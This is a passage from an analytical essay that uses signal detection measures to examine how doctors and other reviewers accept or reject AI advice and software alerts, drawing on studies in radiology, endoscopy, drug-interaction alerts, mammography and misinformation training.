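| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate for correct AI outputs, and nearly the same rate for incorrect ones, with a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −0.6 in both groups. When the AI was right, experts gave up a wrong answer less often than the other group did, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

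The reported difference (p = .042) concerns cases in which the AI was right and a doctor changed their answer. The change was for the worse in 5 of 21 such cases among experts and 6 of 76 among non-experts. A chi-square test on these numbers gives the published p-value, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives .056. In all 11 changes for the worse, the doctor had first agreed with the AI. Distrust of algorithms could explain that, but so could a doctor changing their mind on seeing the video again. In five other cases, doctors moved away from a wrong answer that they shared with the AI.

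These doctors already agreed with most of the AI answers they accepted, so their negative values of c don't show that they were inclined to accept its answers when they disagreed. In disagreements, they switched to the AI's answer 36% of the time when it was right and 29% of the time when it was wrong. For these cases alone, d′ is 0.2 and c is +0.5, which is blanket skepticism, much like the pattern across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed. The AI was right in 240 of the 310 disagreements, and the doctors' final answers were right in 136.

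Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust in the AI would have led to about 16% more correct assessments. That figure includes the 165 correct suggestions the doctors disregarded but does not subtract the 55 cases in which the doctors were right and the AI was wrong. With those subtracted, the net gain would have been about 11 percentage points.

The doctors often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, only that it "did not feel right". The software marked suspicious areas on the video, and the doctors may have been responding to whether the mark was steady or flickered. A steady mark was present in 82% of the changes that corrected a mistake, but in only 38% of those that introduced one. Doctors who learned to give flickering marks less weight would become more discerning, without having to trust the AI more overall.

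### Falling rejection rates in a hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied the routine use of an AI that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. An American hospital system installed the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, including some from before the AI was installed.

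In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate stayed roughly level after that. Over the whole period with AI, they agreed with 84% of its positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this gap to mean that radiologists accept negative findings more readily. But the AI flagged only about 11% of scans, so the same number of disagreements makes up a much larger share of positive findings than of negative ones. As a share of all scans, the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, at 1.7% and 1.6%.

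Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, even after years of use, and experience had no clear relationship with agreement. Luck probably explains part of the variation between radiologists. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and saw about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting a flag, about one in 24 would reject at least three out of seven.

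The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists became better at recognizing correct flags, or that they started to accept flags of every kind. The table shows two hypothetical ways this fall could happen, assuming 85% of the flags are correct.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | .75 | .42 | 0.9 | −0.24 | 30% |
| Later, if the threshold fell | .91 | .68 | 0.9 | −0.90 | 12% |
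| Later, if discernment rose | .98 | .30 | 2.6 | −0.76 | 12% |

Of every 1,000 flags, 150 are wrong, and the radiologists accept 63 of these in the first year. They accept 102 if their threshold falls and 45 if their discernment rises. The rejection rate falls by the same amount in both cases. It would also fall if the AI became more accurate and the radiologists didn't change.

The same problem limits a proposal by the radiologist Nina Kottler, who told Knowable Magazine that hospitals should monitor how often radiologists agree with an AI. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 results out of 100, Kottler would talk to that radiologist. This makes sense, because the radiologist is probably accepting about four wrong results. But a radiologist who accepts 95 out of 100 may be rejecting the five wrong ones or any other five.

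To help judge which flags were right, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected a flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases and both found none in 65%. Some of the rejections may therefore have been mistakes. But the percentages imply only about 26 patients, doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random, and a new clot can form between scans.

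Having other radiologists reread the scans is more informative. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* did this for a different group of 3,316 patients. The original reports missed 60 clots and included 9 false positives, while the AI missed 23 clots and produced 2 false positives. When the AI alone reported a clot, it was nearly always right. If the flags in the American hospitals were as reliable, most of the early rejections were mistakes, and a lower threshold for accepting flags would have helped patients even without better discernment.

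### Doctors who override drug alerts

Hospital software was warning doctors about dangerous drug interactions long before radiologists had AI. Most of it follows fixed rules. In the studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed, doctors overrode between 56% and 96% of interaction alerts. The share of these overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

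Prescribers were right to override many of the alerts. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. The software raised false alarms because it checked for interactions over too long a period and ignored relevant facts about the patient. One combination of blood thinners caused half of the alerts.

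Doctors also override alerts deliberately. One hospital required doctors to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger, before they could prescribe a drug combination that the software had blocked. They still overrode 65% of the alerts, according to *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. An override can mean that the doctor took the warning seriously. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors overrode 92% of alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). These overrides would look like rejections in a log that records only whether the doctor kept the prescription.

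Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 alerts, mostly about doses, and doctors' responses to them in a Korean emergency department. They considered only 28 of the alerts relevant to the patient. The doctors followed 13 of these 28. They also followed 8 of the 354 irrelevant ones, not counting 6 that the reviewers couldn't classify. That gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about +1.0, which means the doctors had good discernment but a strict threshold for following alerts. With so few relevant alerts, the best c would be about +1.3 if both kinds of error were equally bad, but only about +0.1 if ignoring a relevant alert were ten times as bad as following an irrelevant one.

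However, the d′ is probably too high, because the reviewers counted an alert as relevant only if it had helped the doctor. That criterion partly guarantees that doctors followed the relevant alerts. In the prescribing logs, by contrast, relevant alerts made up about 7% of those that doctors appeared to override and 8% of those they appeared to follow, which would mean almost no discernment. The logs are flawed too, because doctors often removed a drug after an alert and ordered it again within 48 hours.

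*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that after many false alarms, clinicians may override alerts automatically and overlook the ones that could prevent harm. They would then have lost discernment as well as raised their threshold, because they can't judge alerts they haven't read. High override rates alone don't prove that this has happened, since a doctor who judged every alert correctly would also override most of them. But *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 32% of them inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

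A threshold that suits a poor tool leads experts to reject too many correct answers from a good one. Suppose a doctor with the d′ and c calculated from Park and colleagues' review starts using an AI that is right 85% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is about −0.9. A doctor who kept c at +1.0 would reject more than half of the AI's correct answers.

### When overriding is reasonable

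Doctors have good reasons to override some advice. They may have information the software lacks, for example that a patient has already taken two interacting drugs together without trouble. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had such information. Among cases with the same AI prediction, they gave higher probabilities of an abnormality when it was present than when it was absent, even when they hadn't seen the prediction. This justification is weaker for the endoscopy videos, where the doctors and the AI had the same images.

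Liability can also justify overriding an AI, particularly when it classifies a patient as healthy, because the doctor may be held responsible for a missed disease. But liability can't explain all of the radiologists' behavior. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists reported the higher of their own probability and the AI's, as someone afraid of missing a disease might. The radiologists did not, since they lowered their estimates when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability. For positive findings, liability instead encourages doctors to accept the AI's advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that fear of being blamed for a missed clot may have made radiologists accept more of the AI's flags.

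A doctor who overrides an AI because of information it lacks is being discerning, as long as the doctor accepts its advice in other cases. But having more information doesn't guarantee discernment. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, having the clinical history made radiologists more accurate, but there was no sign that it helped them use the AI's predictions better.

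## What expertise adds to the review of AI output

The simplest way for an expert to check a yes-or-no answer from an AI is to work out the answer independently and accept the AI's answer if the two match. How well this works depends on how often the expert is right and whether the expert and the AI make mistakes on the same cases.

### Checking an answer by working it out again

Suppose a reviewer answers correctly with probability p, whether or not the AI got the case right. When the AI is right, the two agree whenever the reviewer is also right, so H = p. When the AI is wrong, the two agree whenever the reviewer is also wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. F is therefore 1 − p, and since z(1 − p) = −z(p),

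d′ = z(p) − z(1 − p) = 2z(p)

and c is zero.

| Reviewer's own accuracy | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | .60 | .40 | 0.5 |
| 70% | .70 | .30 | 1.0 |
| 80% | .80 | .20 | 1.7 |
| 90% | .90 | .10 | 2.6 |

The AI's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so this reviewer is equally discerning with a good AI and a bad one. But if they accept every answer they agree with and replace the rest with their own, they gain nothing from the AI, because the final answer is always their own. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer is right 80% of the time, the review would lower the final accuracy to 80%.

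To benefit from a better AI, the reviewer has to accept some answers that look wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c for this reviewer is about −1.7, and 95.5% of the final answers would be right. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time could reach 97%. So when the AI is strong, ten more points of reviewer accuracy raise final accuracy by only about 1.5 points, and only if the threshold is set correctly.

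When a question has several possible answers, the reviewer and the AI can both be wrong without agreeing. With five possible answers and wrong answers spread evenly, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time would accept only 5% of the AI's errors but still reject 20% of its correct answers, which gives a d′ of 2.5 and raises c to +0.4. In practice, one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and the reviewer and the AI may both choose it.

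### When the expert and the AI fail on the same cases

Let a be the AI's accuracy and q the share of the AI's errors on which the reviewer is right. The reviewer's overall accuracy is then p = aH + (1 − a)q, which gives

H = [p − (1 − a)q] / a and F = 1 − q

The table applies this to a reviewer and an AI that are each right 80% of the time.

| Reviewer right on this share of the AI's errors | H | F | d′ | c |
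|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (unrelated errors) | .80 | .20 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 60% | .85 | .40 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| 40% | .90 | .60 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 20% | .95 | .80 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

These four reviewers would score equally well on an exam. Yet the one who is right on 40% of the AI's errors is no more discerning than a reviewer who is right only 70% of the time but whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Expertise therefore helps most when the expert and the AI make mistakes on different cases. For example, radiologists are well suited to reviewing the pulmonary embolism AI that mistook lymph nodes for blood clots, because they easily recognize lymph nodes.

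These reviewers decided without looking at the AI's answers, so, as with the endoscopists, their negative values of c don't show a leaning towards the AI. The radiologists Gaube and colleagues tested had an H of about .90 and an F of about .50. Radiologists who ignored the advice could have produced similar rates if they found the two cases with wrong advice harder than the other six.

People and AI seem to share many mistakes. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where one person had disagreed with the AI, and checked how a second person had answered. Both people had worked alone. The second person gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, even though the first person had answered the cases the AI got wrong correctly. If the second person's answers were treated as reviews of the AI's answers, they would have a d′ of 0.5 and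 a c of −0.3.

An older kind of software also tended to miss the cancers that human readers missed. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The software correctly marked 82% of the cancers that most readers found on their own, but only 27% of those that at least half of the readers missed.

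Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much a reader's skill helps with cancers the software misses. The six readers who best separated cancers from healthy cases would have found about 87% of the cancers the software marked and 62% of those it missed. The other 44 readers would have found about 84% and 55%. The best readers' lead was somewhat larger on the cancers the software missed, but they would still have overlooked more than a third of them. These estimates assume that, among cancers of similar difficulty, readers' misses were unrelated to the software's.

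### Knowing the tool, placing the threshold and daring to object

An expert may also know where a particular tool goes wrong, which is separate from being good at the task. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs. It is right on 90% of 800 routine cases and on 60% of 200 awkward ones, such as scans from an unusual machine. A reviewer who can't judge any of the cases but accepts all the routine outputs and rejects all the awkward ones has an H of .86, an F of .50 and a d′ of 1.1. Someone who answers every case independently with 70% accuracy has the same level of discernment.

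Rejecting all 200 awkward outputs would discard the 120 that are right. A reviewer who also has task skill can use the same knowledge to decide which outputs to check more carefully. The endoscopists, for example, could have treated a flickering mark as a cue to look more closely.

Expertise also changes where the threshold should be. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, a novice 70% and an expert 90%, and their errors are unrelated. When the novice and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right about 71% of the time. When the expert and the AI disagree, the AI is right only 39% of the time. The novice should therefore lean towards the AI and the expert against it, even if they are equally good at spotting its errors. Some of experts' resistance to AI may be correct for this reason.

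But people don't reliably adjust this way. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues divided by performance, high and low performers did not differ systematically in either d′ or c. Experts can also be too strict. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares laypeople doing an art task with professionals doing a dermatology task. Misleading advice lowered the laypeople's accuracy by 17 percentage points and the professionals' by only 7, which makes the professionals look better protected. The table shows what happened when a participant's first answer conflicted with the AI's. Its d′ and c values are calculated from the published averages.

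| | Laypeople, art | Professionals, dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Took the AI's right answer over their own wrong one | 31% | 10% |
| Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 33% | 15% |
| d′ | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| c | +0.5 | +1.2 |

When advice contradicted their own judgment, neither group could tell whether it was right. Bad advice harmed the professionals' performance less because they rejected nearly all advice that contradicted them. In an experiment with only misleading advice, this would have looked like discernment. According to the paper, the comparison between the groups is descriptive because their tasks also differed.

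Finally, a reviewer has to be willing to act on a doubt. Suppose the discerning reviewer from the first set of examples, with an H of .90 and an F of .20, loses confidence and voices only half of their objections. H rises to .95 and F to .60, so d′ falls from 2.1 to 1.4 and c from −0.2 to −0.9. This reviewer still recognizes 80% of the errors but appears less discerning and more accepting in the record. Training in the task would do little for this reviewer, who needs a reason to speak up.

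Reviewers can also be more confident than their skill warrants. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that experts tend to discount even advice that is better than their own judgment. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The paper itself classifies people by how expert they believe they are, not by their credentials. This distinction matters because believing they are experts can make people object more often without making their objections any better.

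### Word puzzles and the claim that experts are "just as susceptible"

Benk and Miller measured task knowledge alongside d′ and c in their word-puzzle experiment. They randomly assigned participants to one of five interfaces. One had no AI. Three gave recommendations, the first on their own, the second with explanations and signs of uncertainty, and the third with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth offered tools for exploring the evidence but gave no recommendation. The AI's help came from prepared outputs of the language model GPT-4, which were 70% accurate.

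Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity (d′), but task knowledge had no effect on their response criterion (c). None of the interfaces significantly changed d′ compared with having no AI, but the three with recommendations lowered c by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.21. The interface without recommendations lowered c by 0.09, which was not significant. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are "just as susceptible" as novices to the shift in c that recommendations cause.

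The paper's analysis doesn't show whether knowledge protects people, because it doesn't test whether recommendations move the threshold, c, less for people who know a lot than for people who know little. Suppose recommendations lower the novices' c from 1.3 to 0.9 but leave the experts' c at 1.1. If half of each group gets recommendations, both groups average 1.1. Knowledge would then have no overall effect on c, even though recommendations changed only the novices' threshold.

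The "experts" were also members of the public who scored well on a measure of prior knowledge, and Benk and Miller list a test with expert populations as future work. In this experiment, c concerns the puzzle's theme, not the AI's answer, so it can't show whether experts defer to AI as much as novices do.

The lower threshold may not have been a bias. Benk and Miller describe people without recommendations as conservative, meaning reluctant to say that a theme was present. A recommendation that reduced this reluctance moved them closer to neutral. That was an improvement if themes were present about half the time and missing a theme was as bad as reporting one that wasn't there.

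### Whether experience predicts who gains from AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for traits that distinguish radiologists who benefit from AI. They analyzed 140 radiologists' estimates of the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, made with and without an AI's predictions. Error was the distance between a radiologist's probability and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI reduced some radiologists' errors by up to 1.4 points and increased others' by up to 1.3.

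To work out how well a perfect predictor could do, the researchers first divided the radiologists by how much each had actually gained, correcting for chance. The upper half improved by 0.47 points and the lower half got worse by 0.36. Then they tried to use years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and experience with AI tools to predict each radiologist's gain. The radiologists predicted to gain less improved by 0.09 points, and those predicted to gain more improved by 0.07. These traits didn't predict improvements in the area under the ROC curve either.

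These results rule out a strong effect of experience but not a moderate one. The confidence interval for each of the two predicted groups runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the real difference could be perhaps half as large as the one between the actual winners and losers. Experience with AI tools in general also differs from knowing the weak points of the AI in the experiment.

Unaided accuracy was no better at predicting gains from AI. When Yu and colleagues calculated unaided error and gains from the same cases, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add 0.36 points of gain, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two. Using the same cases can create a false relationship because a radiologist who does badly on them has often had some bad luck. Without that bad luck, the radiologist does better on a second reading, and the improvement looks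 like a benefit of AI. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

The size of the AI's error mattered more. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the correct one, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, they got worse by 17 points, so on average their professional training did not protect them from the AI's worst mistakes.

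This is consistent with the finding that specialists are more discerning, because a person's gain from AI is a poor measure of discernment. In the earlier example, the novice is right 70% of the time, the expert 90% and the AI 85%. When they disagree with the AI, both switch to its answer 60% of the time if it is right. If it is wrong, the novice switches 50% of the time and the expert 10%. The expert has a d′ of 1.5 and the novice 0.3, but the AI raises the expert's accuracy by 4 percentage points and the novice's by 10, because the novice had more mistakes for it to correct.

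Agarwal and Moehring, who led the large experiment with Stanford X-rays, are also authors of this analysis, and the data probably overlap, so the two are not independent evidence. Other studies give mixed results:

- *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional breast scans, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.
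- In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced radiologists gained the most. Across all radiologists, however, accuracy rose only from 75% to 78%, and the increase was not significant.
- *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, another meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians with AI were less accurate than senior ones with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant.

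The fracture result is about how accurate readers were with AI, not how much AI improved their accuracy. It fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that better readers remain more accurate than others when they use AI.

Years of experience may also be only a rough measure of skill. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot study, radiologists with up to ten years in their position had a detection rate of 72%, compared with 53% for trainees, but the two groups did not differ significantly in specificity or on ROC measures. Radiologists who read more than 100 cases a week had lower specificity than those who read no more than 20 (59% against 75%), again without a significant difference on ROC measures. These differences could come from different thresholds as easily as from different levels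 of skill, but the study was too small to tell.

### Software that seemed to hinder the best mammogram readers

Experts may even have more to lose than novices. The original analysis of the experiment with 50 mammogram readers found no significant average effect of the software. Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the software had helped some readers and hindered others, which the average would not show.

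They scored each reader's unaided performance as detection rate plus specificity minus one, so that perfect reading scores 1 and indiscriminate reading scores 0. The scores ranged from .37 to .76. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They then used both numbers in a regression model to estimate how likely a given reader was to catch a given cancer with and without the software.

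For the 44 readers who scored below .65, the software raised the detection rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or less than one extra cancer per reader. For the six who scored .65 or above, it lowered the detection rate on the 15 hard cancers by 14.5 points, from about 40% to 26%, or about two fewer cancers per reader. The software failed to mark most of the hard cancers, so a natural explanation is that the missing marks reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious.

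Povyakalo and colleagues rightly call their analysis exploratory. They chose the cutoff of .65 after seeing where the estimated effect changed direction. The six best readers also ranked highest partly through luck, a problem that Yu and colleagues describe too. The six found 40% of the hard cancers without the software, while the other readers found 29%. If that lead had been entirely luck, the six would have dropped to about 29% on any other reading, which would account for 11 of the 14.5 points they lost. Some of the lead was surely skill, so luck explains less than that, but it could still explain much of the loss.

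Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck mattered much, because readers' scores were not significantly correlated with their detection rates (p = .08). With 50 readers, a p-value that close to the usual cutoff doesn't rule out a correlation.

The largest drop the model estimated for any reader and cancer was 43 points among cancers the software had marked correctly, but only 16 points among those it hadn't. If missing marks had misled the best readers, the losses should have been worst where the marks were missing. However, such extreme estimates rest on very few readers, so they may mean little.

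The six best readers may not have been the most discerning as measured by d′ either. Consider two readers with a d′ of 2.0 for the question "is there a cancer?". One has a neutral threshold and scores .68, and the other flags only very suspicious cases (a c of +1) and scores .48. They would fall on opposite sides of the cutoff despite equal skill. Because the reanalysis reports the software's effect on detection rates but not on specificity, it can't show whether the best readers became less discerning or just more reluctant to recall women.

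### Separating skill from threshold without checking every case

Laboratory experiments separate skill from threshold by using cases with known answers. At work, nobody knows the truth about most cases, and differences between experts are easy to misread. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, point out that researchers usually attribute differences between decision-makers to preferences alone, such as how much each one minds missing a disease. Their method, which they apply to radiologists, also allows skill to vary, and it can partly recover both skill and preferences if cases are assigned more or less at random.

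In an invented example, two radiologists are each randomly assigned 1,000 patients. The first diagnoses a disease in 100 of them and misses 20 who later turn out to have it. The second diagnoses it in 150 and misses 40. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of sick people, so the second radiologist found about 20 fewer of them and raised about 70 more false alarms. A lower threshold for diagnosis alone would have produced more false alarms but fewer misses, so the second radiologist is less skilled. Random assignment lets us conclude this without knowing how many patients were sick.

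The comparison isn't always so clear. If the second radiologist had diagnosed 150 patients and missed only 10, the cause could have been a lower threshold, greater skill or both, so the method only partly recovers threshold and skill.

Since the best threshold depends on discernment, a less skilled radiologist should diagnose on weaker evidence than a skilled one when missing a disease would be very harmful. A manager who notices the resulting false alarms and orders this radiologist to require stronger evidence would cause more missed diagnoses.

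A hospital or company could use the same reasoning to assess people who review AI output. It would assign outputs to reviewers at random, count how many each reviewer rejects, and record the errors later found in the outputs they accepted. A reviewer who rejects 150 of 1,000 outputs and lets 40 errors through is less discerning than one who rejects 100 and lets 20 through. The ranking holds even if only half of the missed errors are found, as long as that share is the same for both reviewers.

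## Changes to the review procedure and what each one moves

A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch more of an AI's mistakes can warn them about the AI, have the AI explain its answers, show them how confident it is, or hide its answers until they have reached their own. Any of these changes could make the radiologists more discerning, or only more likely to reject the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

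The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment accepted about 90% of right diagnoses and 50% of wrong ones. If a warning cut their acceptance of wrong diagnoses to 30% only by raising their threshold for accepting any diagnosis, their acceptance of right ones would fall to about 78%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the warning would then stop one error in every 100 diagnoses and make the radiologists reject about 12 more right ones. A warning that improved their discernment could stop the same error without making them reject more right diagnoses.

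### Telling people to be skeptical

Peters and Scharlau tested a warning much like the disclaimers that chatbots display. In four experiments, 131 people either sorted images of geometric shapes into two types or distinguished photographs from AI-generated pictures. The mock-up AI was right about 90% of the time at the start and end, but its accuracy dropped in steps to 45% in the middle. One group heard that the AI was very good despite some errors and that they should use its answers. The other group also heard that the AI's errors can be obvious to people, that intuition helps to spot them, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

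Peters and Scharlau conclude that the cautious instruction made performance slightly worse. The AI's help raised d′ by 0.85 in the cautious group and by 0.89 in the other, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and one of the four experiments showed a benefit. This d′ measures how well people classified the images. Their acceptance counts also show how well they told right advice from wrong:

| Group | H | F | d′ | c |
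|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use the AI | .86 | .46 | 1.17 | −0.49 |
| Told to be cautious | .85 | .44 | 1.19 | −0.45 |

The cautious group accepted slightly less advice, both correct and incorrect, as expected with a higher threshold, but the statistical tests favored no difference between the groups.

Even if the instruction had worked, more caution would have been a mistake, because both groups were already too strict. About 80% of the advice was right, so the best c was around −1.2, which would have given 82% correct classifications. Both groups classified about 79% correctly, about the same as someone who copied every suggestion would have.

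People's reported trust also had more to do with the threshold than with discernment. Those who reported more trust gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice (correlations of .38 and −.39). Distrust rose after the run of bad advice and stayed higher, yet people performed as well with the AI afterwards as before.

The participants were students and online volunteers who read the instruction once. Peters and Scharlau suggest that distrust may be more useful to experts, and they cite an experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* studied a different task, in which people checked extracted information for errors. What they learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information during the check both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

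### Games that taught people to doubt the news

Research on fake news has the same problem. A reader may be good at telling true headlines from false ones, or may simply disbelieve most headlines. Here H is the share of true headlines the reader believes, and F is the share of false headlines they believe.

The best-known training tool is Bad News, a browser game in which players build a following by spreading misinformation and learn six common tricks for doing so. Early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used ROC curves to reanalyze five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. The games made players more inclined to call any headline false, and they did not improve discrimination when the true and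 false headlines were comparable.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also describe an experiment by Clayton and colleagues that tested something closer to an AI disclaimer, a general warning about misleading information on social media. The warning lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

Other teams have found much the same. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports four replications that included more true tweets than the original study. The game reduced belief in false tweets, but reduced belief in true ones as much or nearly as much.

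One study of 1,002 people in India did find a clear improvement in discrimination, with a standardized effect of 0.45. However, everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. The improvement disappeared, with an effect of 0.04, and this time the game didn't make people reliably more skeptical either.

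Researchers who developed and defended the game have since looked for ways to improve it. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that such games may affect how people judge real news, and propose adding exercises with feedback. Seabrooke and colleagues list the results of one of that paper's experiments, which had 2,558 participants. The game alone made players more skeptical (an effect of 0.35) and didn't reliably change discrimination. With feedback exercises, the rise in skepticism was only 0.16 and discrimination improved by 0.06. Feedback is a plausible way to teach discernment because it shows people which of their judgments were wrong, but this improvement was very small. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that the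 dispute continues.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that people may become more skeptical because headlines look less believable to them, rather than because they demand more evidence. Similarly, a warning about an AI could make all of its outputs look less sound without changing how sound an output must look before a reviewer accepts it. Whether the outputs look worse or the reviewer's standard rises, the reviewer would reject more outputs, both correct and incorrect. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that such added doubt probably does more harm than good, since most of the news people see is true. The same argument applies to an AI that is usually right, unless its errors are very harmful.

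### Boxes on the X-ray or similar past cases

Explanations could improve discernment directly if wrong answers came with visibly worse explanations than right ones. They could also just make every answer more persuasive.

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, first alone and then with a diagnosis from a simulated AI, which they could accept, modify or reject. Three-quarters of the AI's diagnoses were right. The AI gave either a local explanation (a box around the suspicious area) or a global one (similar images from past cases).

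If accuracy with right advice stands for H, and one minus accuracy with wrong advice stands for F, the results are:

| Explanation | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 92.8% | 23.6% | .93 | .76 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| Global | 85.3% | 26.1% | .85 | .74 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

On these figures, boxes made physicians more willing to accept the AI's diagnosis and somewhat more discerning. Physicians accepted noticeably more of its right advice and only slightly more of its wrong advice. The difference in F was not statistically significant. Boxes would therefore improve overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time.

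The gain in discernment is uncertain because, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, people who answer wrongly after wrong advice may not be giving the AI's answer. The difference in d′ would vanish if all of these wrong answers matched the AI's when people saw a box, but only 84% matched when they saw similar cases. That could easily happen if boxes steer people to the AI's answer.

The study also had only about 440 readings with wrong advice, so it could have missed a larger rise in F. If boxes really raised F from .70 to .80, the gain in d′ would shrink to about 0.1, and boxes would help only with an AI that is right more than 57% of the time.

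The physicians' speed is a reason to suspect that much of the effect was on the threshold. With boxes, they spent less time considering the advice and sided with the AI sooner, even when it was wrong. They had already looked at the X-ray without the advice, so the boxes couldn't have shortened that first search, but they may have cut the second look short.

Because every physician saw some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* did compare X-rays with and without marks, but all of its advice was correct, so it measured H and not F.

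Berger and colleagues examined 16 sets of conditions with explanations, covering more than 50,000 decisions by 1,423 people. The explanations ranged from highlighted words in a review to marked features on a skin lesion. Compared with advice alone, they produced no clear overall change in d′ or c. Among dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, explanations did not improve accuracy over plain advice. Benk and Miller's interface with explanations also did not raise d′ in their word puzzles. The heatmaps in the Italian mammography experiment seemed to help, but perhaps only because they revealed the planted errors.

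### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence score helps a reviewer only if it tends to be higher for the AI's right answers than for its wrong ones. This differs from calibration, which means that the stated confidence matches the AI's accuracy. An AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reviewer decide which answers to reject.

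Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, use signal detection theory to work out how much this ability to rank answers matters. They convert the AI's confidence to log-odds and assume that its scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. Call the distance between the peaks s, measured in standard deviations. (Li and Steyvers call it d.) It also gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the AI's scores:

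AUC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance back into a proportion.

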